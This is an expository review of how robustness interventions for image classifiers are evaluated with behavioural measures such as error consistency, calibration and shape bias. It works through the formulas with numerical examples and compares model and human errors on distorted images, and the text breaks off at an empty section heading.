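# Evaluating robustness interventions by behaviour as well as accuracy

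## Why two models with the same accuracy can behave differently

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "boat". Its accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. Accuracy tends to fall when the pictures are blurred, noisy or drawn in an unfamiliar style, and researchers have developed many techniques to limit the fall. They mostly rank these techniques by accuracy on such pictures. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in which pictures they get wrong, what they answer instead, and how confident they are in those answers.

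Two classifiers that each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly have the same accuracy, even if they fail on different pictures. One might fail on 20 pictures that people also struggle with, such as a bear in thick fog, while the other labels the foggy bear correctly but fails on 20 pictures that almost anyone would find easy.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how closely their answers match people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on 80 black silhouettes and compared them with ten people's answers from an earlier experiment. ViT-B/16, a network trained on labelled photographs, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, each named 61 of the 80 correctly. Error consistency measures whether two decision makers get the same items right and wrong. It is 0 when they agree no more than expected from their accuracies alone,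 and 1 when they agree completely. GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 against the human panel and ViT-B/16 scored 0.22, while pairs of people averaged 0.49. GPT-5.5 also gave the most common human answer on 64 silhouettes, against 53 for ViT-B/16. Eighty pictures is a small sample (either accuracy could be off by nearly ten percentage points), so the exact values deserve less weight than the contrast between the models.

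Athreya and Malladi had designers in mind. Vision models now screen chart designs and write image descriptions on behalf of human viewers, and even an accurate model is a poor substitute for those viewers if it makes mistakes where they do not. Scientists who use neural networks as models of human vision have a related problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann argued in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that two systems can reach the same accuracy by very different strategies, and that accuracy becomes less useful for distinguishing them as both approach a perfect score.

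### What counts as a robustness intervention

A robustness intervention is a change to training, data, architecture or input processing that is meant to keep a model reliable on altered inputs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which compared models built for ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most of this research. They counted an intervention as useful only if it raised accuracy on the shifted pictures, and by more than the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures would predict.

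Several families of intervention change the training pictures. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a tiny change to each picture that makes the model fail, and the model then trains on the changed picture with its correct label. A fixed limit caps the size of the change, and a larger limit means stronger adversarial training. In data augmentation, the model trains on randomly altered copies of its pictures, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones. Other researchers train models on distorted pictures, especially blurred ones, and some of them start with heavy blur and sharpen the pictures as training goes on. Training on stylised images replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting, so the model can no longer identify the class from texture and has to use shape.

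Another approach is to train on more pictures, or more varied ones. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on anywhere from about one million to almost a billion pictures.

Aligning a model with human judgments changes what it learns about pictures. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started from a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate those choices, used it to judge a very large number of new triplets, and adjusted existing vision models to match the teacher.

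Filtering at test time does not change the trained model. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred each picture just before the model classified it. Blur can be part of the training, a step before classification, or the test itself, and a finding about one of these does not apply to the others.

### Three kinds of robustness

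"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a model can be robust in one sense but not in another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured each kind of robustness separately across 326 classifiers.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under small changes that an attacker computes to fool the model. Researchers usually measure it by running an attack algorithm on the standard ImageNet test pictures. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the pixels in a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Because the attacker tailors the changes to the model, two models rarely face identical pictures. RobustBench is the standard public ranking, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of its top-ranked ImageNet models and found no sign that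 the more robust ones agreed better with people.

Corruption robustness is how well a model handles image damage that was not designed to fool it. The standard test set, ImageNet-C, consists of the ImageNet test pictures with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital artefacts such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. Hesse and colleagues divide accuracy on these pictures by accuracy on the clean ones, so that a model does not look robust merely because its clean accuracy is high.

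Robustness to new domains is accuracy on pictures that differ in kind from the training photographs. ImageNet-R collects artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-Sketch collects drawings, and three smaller sets contain stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. Hesse and colleagues call this out-of-domain robustness and shorten it to OOD. This can be confusing because most authors use OOD to mean "out-of-distribution", a wider term that includes corruptions.

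Taori and colleagues divided shifts differently, into synthetic shifts, in which a computer modifies existing pictures, and natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs. Stylised pictures, noise and blur are all synthetic under this division. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that one particular network had misclassified. The division matters in practice because robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak guide to robustness to natural ones.

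Whether a test is unfamiliar also depends on what the model saw in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of web pictures, and easily found examples with the kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression that ImageNet-C contains. A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it learned to generalise or because it saw the same kinds of distortion in training. Their replacement test uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

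### The model-vs-human benchmark

Most test sets of this kind do not include human answers. That was acceptable while researchers could assume that people would get nearly everything right, but the assumption fails on badly distorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore included human answers in the model-vs-human benchmark, which they built for their 2021 comparison. It contains 17 datasets of altered pictures and 85,120 trials from 90 people, where a trial is one person's answer to one picture.

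Five of the datasets each apply a single kind of alteration: sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings, silhouettes, and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Five to ten people saw each dataset. The other twelve datasets mostly vary the strength of an alteration, such as contrast, blur, noise or rotation, and four people saw each. Everyone assigned to a dataset saw the same pictures. In an earlier version of the twelve, different people saw different pictures, so researchers could compare accuracy but couldn't check whether a person and a model failed on the same picture.

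Observers sat in a darkened room and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that masked it. They then clicked on one of 16 everyday categories, such as airplane, bear, chair or knife. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 fine-grained classes, including many breeds of dog, so the benchmark converts their outputs to the same 16 categories. It averages the probabilities that the network gives to the fine-grained classes in each category and takes the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

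Two design choices affect how to read the scores. First, the short exposure and the mask are meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, since most of the networks pass information in one direction only. The human accuracies therefore reflect recognition at a glance, and people might do better with more time. Second, the benchmark leaves out the undistorted or easiest version of each graded alteration, and any condition where average human accuracy falls below 20 percent. It drops the low-accuracy conditions because people who cannot recognise a picture are guessing, and comparing models with guesses is not informative.

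Each dataset has few observers by the standards of online surveys, and for most of the distortions "human behaviour" means the behaviour of four people. The researchers defend this as normal practice in perception research, where a few people complete many trials under tight control of timing, screen and viewing distance.

### Two reasons to measure behaviour

One practical reason to look past accuracy is that an intervention can have side effects that matter to the model's users. Evaluators can assess these without comparing the model with people. Hesse and colleagues scored their classifiers on nine properties, including calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and how often the model is right), class balance (whether some classes fare much worse than others) and object focus (whether the model relies on the object or on its background). A clinic that refers only low-confidence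 scans to a specialist may need good calibration more than an extra point of accuracy. A team surveying wildlife for one rare species has reason to worry about class balance, which adversarial training made worse in Hesse and colleagues' data.

The other reason to compare errors is to infer what strategy a model uses. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should find the same individual pictures hard. If their errors coincide no more often than chance predicts, they are probably using different strategies. Similar errors don't establish that the strategy is shared, because different procedures can produce the same output. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, order a list in different ways but return the same result. Behavioural evidence can therefore count against a shared strategy much more firmly than it can establish one.

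The inference also depends on using pictures of the right difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people and models make so few errors on clear pictures that a model can look well aligned with people for that reason alone. This is why so much of the work uses distorted images, even where nobody expects to meet them in practice.

A measure can help describe a model's strategy without showing how good the model is. Shape bias, for example, is the share of a model's answers to cue-conflict images that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Whether high or low, it is evidence about the model's strategy, but treating a higher value as better requires a further argument. Hesse and colleagues do treat it as better, though they concede that some applications may benefit from attention to texture.

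### Human-likeness as a yardstick

Many behavioural measures use people as the reference. This needs no defence when the goal is to model human vision or to replace human viewers. For other purposes, the argument is indirect. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human perception stays reliable when the setting changes and that people's uncertainty tends to track their mistakes, whereas networks are often confidently wrong. A network that organised pictures as people do might share some of these strengths, and the team's adjusted models did generalise better on most of the tests they tried. Xu and colleagues add interpretability and trust to the benefits, presumably because people can more easily foresee the failures of a system that fails as they do.

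People also disagree with one another, so the level of agreement between people is a sensible upper limit for a model's score. Xu and colleagues insist on this baseline because a model's low score means nothing where human observers share no pattern of errors.

However, how human-like a model appears depends on the task. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats human alignment as a property with many dimensions and tests it in six ways, from judgments of gloss to the parts of a picture that people find informative. Across Athreya and Malladi's four tasks, the rankings of models by human-likeness had correlations of between 0.15 and 0.62 from one task to another, so calling a model "human-like" is not very informative unless the task is named.

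A more basic objection is that a system better than people has to differ from them, because it is right where they are wrong. In a test by Li and colleagues, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, even though the people had two and a half seconds per picture, far longer than the 200 milliseconds of the older benchmark. Some of the lost agreement follows from the difference in accuracy alone. If a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a model gets 95, they must disagree about at least 15 pictures, and error consistency between them cannot rise above about 0.35. Wolff and colleagues point out that only a model with roughly human accuracy can reach the top of that scale. An intervention can therefore lower a model's human-likeness score simply by raising its accuracy well above human level.

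Accuracy does not fully determine error consistency, however. The model's five remaining errors could all fall on pictures that the person also missed, giving an error consistency of 0.35, or all on pictures that the person got right, giving about −0.09. The model's accuracy would be the same in both cases. A model can also be moderately more accurate than people and still make human-like errors. Four of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested were more accurate than the human panel on silhouettes but agreed with it about as well as people agree with each other.

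A second objection is that human-like errors may be undesirable even when they are attainable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes complementarity as a person and an AI system using their abilities so that each side's errors are reduced or corrected. This works best when their errors do not coincide. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a study of people making decisions with AI advice, holds that the ideal team's mistakes overlap as little as possible. In the experiment where the AI's errors matched people's most closely, its advice helped less than in the others.

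If each of the two classifiers from the beginning is paired with a person who also gets 80 of the 100 pictures right and fails on the 20 hard ones, the two teams have different limits. The classifier with human-like errors fails on the same 20, so its team cannot get more than 80 right by choosing between the two answers. The other classifier fails only where the person succeeds, so its team would get all 100 right if it always chose the correct answer. How close a real team comes to 100 depends on whether the person knows when to overrule the classifier on each picture. That should be simple on the easy pictures, but on a hard one, such as the foggy bear, the person would have to trust an answer they cannot check.

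## What each behavioural measure computes and what it leaves out

A behavioural measure reduces a list of answers to a single number. For each picture, the list gives the correct class, the model's answer and its confidence, and sometimes the answers of human observers. A single number can't preserve all of this, so two models with very different lists can get the same score, and an intervention can raise a score without improving the property it is named after. Both problems follow from the formulas alone, and small made-up examples can demonstrate them.

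### Scores for a single model

Relative robustness is accuracy on altered pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. A model that correctly labels 90 of 100 clean pictures, and 63 of them when they are distorted, has a relative robustness of 63/90 = 0.70. Hesse and colleagues use this ratio for all three kinds of robustness. For attacks and new domains, they compute several ratios and combine them with a geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. A model with a ratio of 0.40 under one attack and 0.10 under another gets √(0.40 × 0.10) = 0.20. If any one attack brings accuracy to zero, the combined score is also zero.

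Dividing by clean accuracy can make a weaker model look more robust. If a second model gets 60 clean pictures and 48 distorted ones right, its ratio is 0.80, higher than the first model's 0.70, even though it fails on 15 more distorted pictures. Likewise, if a new training method lowers clean accuracy from 80 to 70 and leaves distorted accuracy at 56, relative robustness rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Taori and colleagues would not count that as a useful intervention, because accuracy on the distorted pictures has not gone up. A model that gives every picture the same answer has a perfect ratio of 1, because it is equally inaccurate before and after distortion. The ratio shows how much of its accuracy a model keeps, but it should be reported with clean accuracy.

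Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model classifies 60 pictures with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 54 right (0.90). It classifies the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 22 right (0.55). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

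This model is right on 76 of the 100 pictures. If it reported a confidence of 0.76 for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify which answers are wrong. A clinic that refers low-confidence scans to a specialist could not use it, because every scan would have the same confidence. Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also cancel within a group, if the model is overconfident on some pictures and underconfident on others.

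Hesse and colleagues sort the answers into 15 groups. Because critics object to fixed group boundaries, the team also computes an adaptive version of the error, which fits the boundaries to the data and treats each class separately. They report the geometric mean of the two errors, which is no longer a gap in percentage points. For example, SwinV2, a network near the top of their overall ranking, scores 0.0040, but this does not mean that its confidence is off by 0.4 points. They compute the score on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a good value is not evidence that confidence stays reliable on altered ones.

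Class balance is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracies on the individual classes. A model with 80 percent accuracy on each of four classes scores 1, while one with accuracies of 100, 100, 100 and 20 percent scores 0.65 despite having the same average. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the score never falls below 0.5, and a badly unbalanced model can still get a score that seems high. Hesse and colleagues combine this score with a similar one for average confidence per class.

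A model that performs equally badly on every class has perfect class balance. One with 50 percent accuracy on all four classes scores 1, while one with 90, 90, 90 and 60 percent scores 0.87 despite being better on every class. With many classes, complete failure on one of them also barely lowers the score. A model with 80 percent accuracy on 999 classes and 0 percent on the remaining one still scores 0.97. The score would therefore not be useful for a wildlife survey looking for that one species.

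Object focus is 1 minus the drop in accuracy when each object is pasted onto a background from a random class instead of one from another picture of the same class. A model that falls from 85 to 78 percent scores 0.93. The measure leaves out overall accuracy, so a model that gets 30 percent right on both backgrounds scores 1.

Shape bias comes from cue-conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin:

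shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias counts only answers that name an image's shape or texture, so a model that names the shape on 30 of 100 cue-conflict images, the texture on 10 and some other class on 60 has a shape bias of 30/40 = 0.75. A model that names the shape on 60 images and the texture on 40 has a shape bias of only 0.60, although it identifies the shape twice as often. An intervention that only damages texture recognition could turn 30 of those 40 texture answers into unrelated ones, which would raise shape bias to 60/70 = 0.86 without the model recognising any more shapes. Researchers also disagree about whether cue-conflict images isolate reliance on shape.

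### Error consistency

To compute error consistency, an evaluator gives two decision makers the same pictures and records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted the measure from Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between raters, and the score is often called kappa.

Observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is coincidence. As Athreya and Malladi point out, two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on 90.5 percent of the pictures even if their errors are unrelated. For accuracies p and q, two unrelated classifiers are both right with probability pq and both wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so:

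expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the largest amount there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two classifiers that each get 80 of 100 pictures right, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa then depends on how many pictures both get wrong.

| Shared errors | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
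|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 15 | 75 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Four shared errors give a kappa of 0 because a classifier that fails on 20 percent of all pictures would by chance fail on 20 percent of the other classifier's 20 errors. The lowest possible value in this example is −0.25. Kappa can reach −1 only if both classifiers are right exactly half the time and each fails where the other succeeds.

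Athreya and Malladi rewrite the numerator of kappa as twice the difference between the share of pictures that both get right and the share that coincidence would give. For 15 shared errors, this is 2 × (0.75 − 0.64) = 0.22. The numerator is therefore twice a covariance. When a model is compared with a panel of people, the covariance is between the model's success on a picture and the share of people who succeed on it, so kappa is positive when the model tends to fail on the pictures that people find hard.

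An evaluator can produce a high kappa by mixing easy and hard pictures. Suppose half of a test set is clear and half is badly distorted. Two classifiers each get 95 percent of the clear pictures and 25 percent of the distorted ones right, and their errors are unrelated within each half, so kappa is 0 in both halves. Over the whole set, each classifier is right 60 percent of the time, expected agreement is 0.52, observed agreement is 0.765, and kappa is 0.51. Kappa rises only because distortion makes pictures harder for both classifiers. In their 2026 study of distorted images, Xu and colleagues warn against pooling conditions that differ in difficulty. The model-vs-human benchmark removes most of this effect by computing kappa separately for each strength of each distortion and then averaging.

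### When accuracies differ

The formula also gives the maximum kappa for two classifiers with unequal accuracies. If one classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right and another gets 50, they must disagree on at least 40 pictures, so observed agreement is at most 0.60. Expected agreement is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so the highest possible kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. Kappa reaches 0.2 only if the weaker classifier also fails on all ten pictures that the stronger one misses.

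In general, if p is the higher accuracy and q the lower:

highest possible kappa = 2q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

If a person is right 80 percent of the time, the highest error consistency (Cohen's kappa) a model can have with that person is 0.62 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.08 at 99 percent accuracy.

Kappa is 0 when exactly one classifier is perfect. The two agree whenever the imperfect one is right, so observed agreement equals its accuracy, q. Expected agreement is 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q), which is also q, so the difference is zero. If both are perfect, expected agreement is 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and kappa is undefined. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this distorts estimates from small tests. A model with 95 percent accuracy will sometimes get every picture in a short test right, and each such run gives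 a kappa of 0, whichever pictures the model usually fails on.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann counted an answer to a cue-conflict image as correct if it named the shape. Their ten observers averaged about 78 percent correct, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, managed 18 percent. The network's kappa against people was 0.068, compared with an average of 0.331 between pairs of people. But a large gap in accuracy limits kappa, and ResNet-50 could not have scored above roughly 0.12, whichever images it got wrong. Even the two people whose accuracies differed most (62 and 86 percent) could have reached 0.42. ResNet-50 does behave unlike people on these images, since it rarely names the shape, but its accuracy already shows that. The low kappa adds much weaker evidence than a comparison with 0.331 suggests.

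Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann acknowledge in their appendix that kappa is not independent of accuracy. Athreya and Malladi argue that the two can vary freely, because accuracy fixes only an average while kappa depends on a covariance. But accuracy also limits how large that covariance can be. If a model makes hardly any errors, the covariance between its errors and another observer's must be small.

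### Error consistency as copying

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa using a model in which one classifier responds to each picture and a second either copies that response, with a fixed probability, or responds independently. They prove that kappa equals the probability of copying if the two classifiers have equal accuracies.

The proof is short when both accuracies are 80 percent. The second classifier copies the first with probability c. The first is right with probability 0.8. When it is, the second is also right if it copies, or if it responds independently and happens to be right, which gives c + 0.8(1 − c). Both are therefore right with probability 0.8 × (c + 0.8(1 − c)) = 0.64 + 0.16c. Chance accounts for 0.64, so copying adds 0.16c. It adds the same amount to the probability that both are wrong, so kappa's numerator is 2 × 0.16c = 0.32c. The denominator is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, so kappa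 is c.

The case of 15 shared errors fits this description, with a kappa of 0.6875. Copying at that rate would reproduce an average of 13.75 of the first classifier's 20 errors, and coincidence would add another 1.25, for a total of 15. A vision model cannot copy people's answers because it does not see them. The copying probability describes how strongly two sets of results overlap, and the overlap could have many explanations.

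When accuracies differ, Klein and colleagues show that kappa equals the copying probability times a factor for the mismatch. If people are right with probability h and the model that "copies" them is right with probability m, the factor is:

mismatch factor = 2h(1 − h) / (h(1 − m) + m(1 − h))

If a model copies people who are 80 percent accurate, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a factor of 0.73 for a model with 60 percent accuracy, 1 for one with 80 percent and 1.39 for one with 95 percent. A kappa of 0.20 would thus correspond to a copying probability of 0.28 for the least accurate of these models and 0.14 for the most accurate. If the person copies the 95 percent model instead, the factor drops from 1.39 to 0.41.

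The factor equals 1 for every model when people are right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pictures that people get wrong about as often as right, so that kappa equals the copying probability whatever the model's accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but the model's accuracy still limits how high kappa can go. On 100 such pictures, a person makes 50 errors and a model with 90 percent accuracy makes 10. If the model copied more than 20 percent of the person's responses, it would make more than 10 errors on average, so its kappa cannot exceed 0.2.

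Their practical advice also differs slightly from what the proof requires. They suggest an accuracy of around 75 percent, and no more than 90, following the usual practice of keeping tasks easy enough for observers to stay motivated. With people at 75 percent, the mismatch factor ranges from 0.79 for a model at 55 percent to 1.36 for a model at 95 percent, so studies that follow this advice should report accuracies alongside kappa. Random variation is also large enough to make many published rankings uncertain, as Klein and colleagues found.

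### Which wrong answer

Two classifiers can fail on exactly the same pictures, and so have a kappa of 1, while making very different mistakes. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems that misclassify the same bears and nothing else, one taking them for cats and the other for books. The paper compares the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who both miss a question may have little in common, but two who keep choosing the same wrong options probably share a misunderstanding.

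Misclassification agreement uses only the pictures that both classifiers get wrong and applies the kappa formula to the labels they give. Observed agreement is the share of these pictures on which the two give the same wrong answer. To find expected agreement, an evaluator multiplies the two classifiers' rates of using each label on these pictures and adds up the products.

Suppose two classifiers misclassify the same 15 pictures. Each labels six of them "cat", six "dog" and three "boat", and their labels match on nine pictures. Observed agreement is 9/15 = 0.60, expected agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, and misclassification agreement is 0.24/0.64 = 0.38. The correction for chance agreement matters when one label dominates both classifiers' errors. If each answers "cat" 12 times and "dog" three times, and they match on 11 pictures, observed agreement rises to 0.73, but expected agreement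 rises to 0.68, so misclassification agreement falls to 0.17.

Misclassification agreement can depend on very few pictures. If two accurate models have only two errors in common, and both call the first picture a cat and the second a dog, their score is 1. For this reason, Xu and colleagues considered the measure less informative on undistorted pictures in their 2026 study. It is useless with only two classes, because two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer. It also treats near and distant mistakes alike. If one model calls a bear a cat, the disagreement counts the same whether the other calls it a dog or a book.

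The 2024 paper also proposes class-level error similarity, which compares how two systems distribute their wrong answers over the classes. It requires only a confusion matrix for each system, so the two systems need not be tested on the same images. For language models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers directly and bases expected agreement on the two models' accuracies.

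Athreya and Malladi count how often a model gives the most common human answer. This count differs from the model's accuracy only because of silhouettes on which that answer is wrong. On those silhouettes, ViT-B/16 answered correctly eight more times than it repeated the human mistake, while GPT-5.5, which had the same overall accuracy, repeated the mistake three more times than it answered correctly. The count ignores how divided people were, so matching an answer that four of ten people gave counts as much as matching a unanimous one.

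### The human noise ceiling

The human noise ceiling is usually the average kappa over all pairs of observers. If three people have pairwise kappas of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the ceiling is 0.50. A model that averages 0.35 against the same three people reaches 70 percent of the ceiling (0.35/0.50).

The average can hide large differences between people: among the 45 pairs of observers in Athreya and Malladi's data, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Athreya and Malladi score a model against the whole panel, while the ceiling compares individuals, so they checked whether this gives the model an advantage. When they scored each person against the other nine, the mean was 0.487 instead of 0.489, which is practically no difference.

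The name "ceiling" is misleading, however, because a model can exceed it without being superhuman in any interesting sense. Suppose everyone has a 90 percent chance of recognising each picture in one half of a test and a 30 percent chance for each picture in the other half. Lapses and lucky guesses make people inconsistent, so the kappa between two of them is only 0.375. A model that recognises every picture in the easy half and none in the hard half has a kappa of 0.60 with each person, because its results follow the difficulty of the pictures without the randomness in people's answers. Athreya and Malladi's best models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, above the average for pairs of people. Since the most typical person scored 0.616 against the rest of the panel, Athreya and Malladi sensibly interpret the models' scores as the kind of agreement a typical observer shows.

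Some researchers divide a model's score by human agreement. Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement, and Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, does it with error consistency. As with relative robustness, a small denominator can inflate the result. A model with a kappa of 0.35 gets a ratio of 0.70 on a distortion where people's kappa is 0.50, but a model with a kappa of only 0.08 gets 0.80 on a distortion so severe that people's kappa is 0.10. Xu and colleagues avoid the worst cases by excluding conditions where people can only guess.

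### How each score can mislead

Each of these measures is well defined, but features of the model or the test can produce a good score even when the model lacks the property the measure is meant to capture.

| Measure | Question it answers | A way to score well without the property |
|---|---|---|
| Relative robustness | What share of its clean accuracy does the model keep on altered pictures? | Have low accuracy on clean pictures too |
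| Expected calibration error | Does average confidence match accuracy at each level of confidence? | Report the model's overall accuracy as the confidence of every answer |
| Class balance | How evenly does accuracy spread over the classes? | Be equally bad at every class |
| Object focus | How much accuracy does the model lose when the background comes from a random class? | Do badly on both kinds of background |
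| Shape bias | When the model names either the shape or the texture, how often does it name the shape? | Lose the ability to recognise textures, and answer with unrelated classes |
| Error consistency | Do two decision makers fail on the same pictures more often than coincidence would explain? | Take the test on a mixture of very easy and very hard pictures |
| Misclassification agreement | When both are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer more often than coincidence would explain? | Share only two or three errors, and happen to match on them |
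| Score divided by the human noise ceiling | How close does a model's agreement with people come to people's agreement with each other? | Take the test on pictures where people barely agree |

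## Comparing the mistakes of models and people on distorted images

The most direct way to find out whether a model makes human-like mistakes is to show people and models the same distorted pictures and compare their answers. Most researchers who make this comparison use models that others have trained. Collecting the human answers is the most expensive step, so later teams have often reused the pictures and answers from earlier experiments to study new interventions.

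### Networks that fail on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann brought error consistency to this field in 2020 and compared 16 ImageNet networks with ten people on cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper and more accurate later models. On all three image types, error consistency was higher between networks than between people. The highest score, 0.79, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which come from different families and have 18 and 121 layers.

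Error consistency between networks and people was barely above chance on cue-conflict images and edge drawings, and years of progress on ImageNet had not raised it. On cue-conflict images, AlexNet scored 0.080 against people, slightly more than the newer ResNet-50 (0.068). CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had presented it as the best current model of the primate visual system, scored 0.066. Its score against ResNet-50 was 0.71, so by this measure its errors were much like those of an ordinary network. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors only on silhouettes.

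Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. The low error consistency scores on edge drawings and cue-conflict images are weak evidence for this, because unequal accuracies limit how high the scores can be. On edge drawings, people averaged 87 percent correct and ResNet-50 14 percent, so its error consistency with an average person could not have exceeded 0.05. Silhouettes were the only experiment in which better networks came closer to people, and there the two accuracies were 75 and 54 percent, which left room for a score of up to 0.56.

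In an early test of a robustness intervention in the same paper, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared networks trained on different amounts of stylised pictures. As shape bias rose from 20.5 to 81.4 percent, error consistency with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195. But the test counts the shape as the correct answer, so the network with the strongest shape bias was presumably also the most accurate, and its higher accuracy may explain some of the increase in consistency.

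### Accuracy approaches human levels, errors less so

A year later, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 52 models and the 17 datasets of the model-vs-human benchmark. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the datasets, but error consistency had improved much less. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures labelled by another model, was far more accurate than people overall, but its error consistency with them was poor. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, came close to people on every measure, though its error consistency with them was still well below that between people.

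Training on more pictures had a larger effect than any change of architecture or training objective. Eight of the models were self-supervised, meaning they learned from pictures without labels, and most of them behaved like networks trained with labels. The three exceptions were versions of SimCLR, which did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images (pictures that keep only fine detail). SimCLR uses stronger data augmentation than usual. Geirhos and colleagues found the same gains in networks trained with labels and the same augmentation, so the gains came from the augmentation rather than from self-supervision.

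The source of CLIP's success was harder to isolate. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels generated by CLIP was no more robust than a standard one, so better labels are an unlikely explanation. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method of matching pictures to captions did badly on altered images. The method seems to help only when used with a transformer, the type of network in the CLIP model tested.

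The averages over all 17 datasets combine two patterns. On five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and images blurred by low-pass filtering), a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly, and the models trained on the most data came closest to people. On the other twelve, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

Arithmetic accounts for at least some of this difference. On the five datasets, people are more accurate than models, so a model that improves moves closer to human accuracy, and the highest error consistency it can reach rises. If a person recognises 87 percent of the edge drawings, a model's error consistency with that person can be at most 0.09 when the model recognises 24 percent of them and 0.36 when it recognises 60 percent. On the twelve datasets, the best models are already more accurate than people,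 so further gains lower this limit. The paper's results do not show how much of the pattern would remain if accuracies were equal.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that such different networks fail on the same pictures because of their training data. ImageNet contains shortcuts, features such as texture that identify a class in the training pictures but not elsewhere, and any sufficiently flexible network could learn them. If so, two networks with different architectures and the same training pictures should fail on the same pictures more often than two with the same architecture and different training pictures. The team tested this by comparing ResNet-50 with VGG-16, an older design trained on the same pictures, and with another ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures.

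| Images | Error consistency with VGG-16 (different design, same pictures) | Error consistency with a stylised-trained ResNet-50 (same design, different pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five datasets, but only narrowly on silhouettes. Accuracy also complicates this comparison, since a network trained on stylised pictures should recognise far more of them than a standard one, and that alone would lower the score. Even so, the table suggests that changing the training pictures can have a larger effect than a new architecture on which pictures a network fails to recognise.

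### Children, adults and networks

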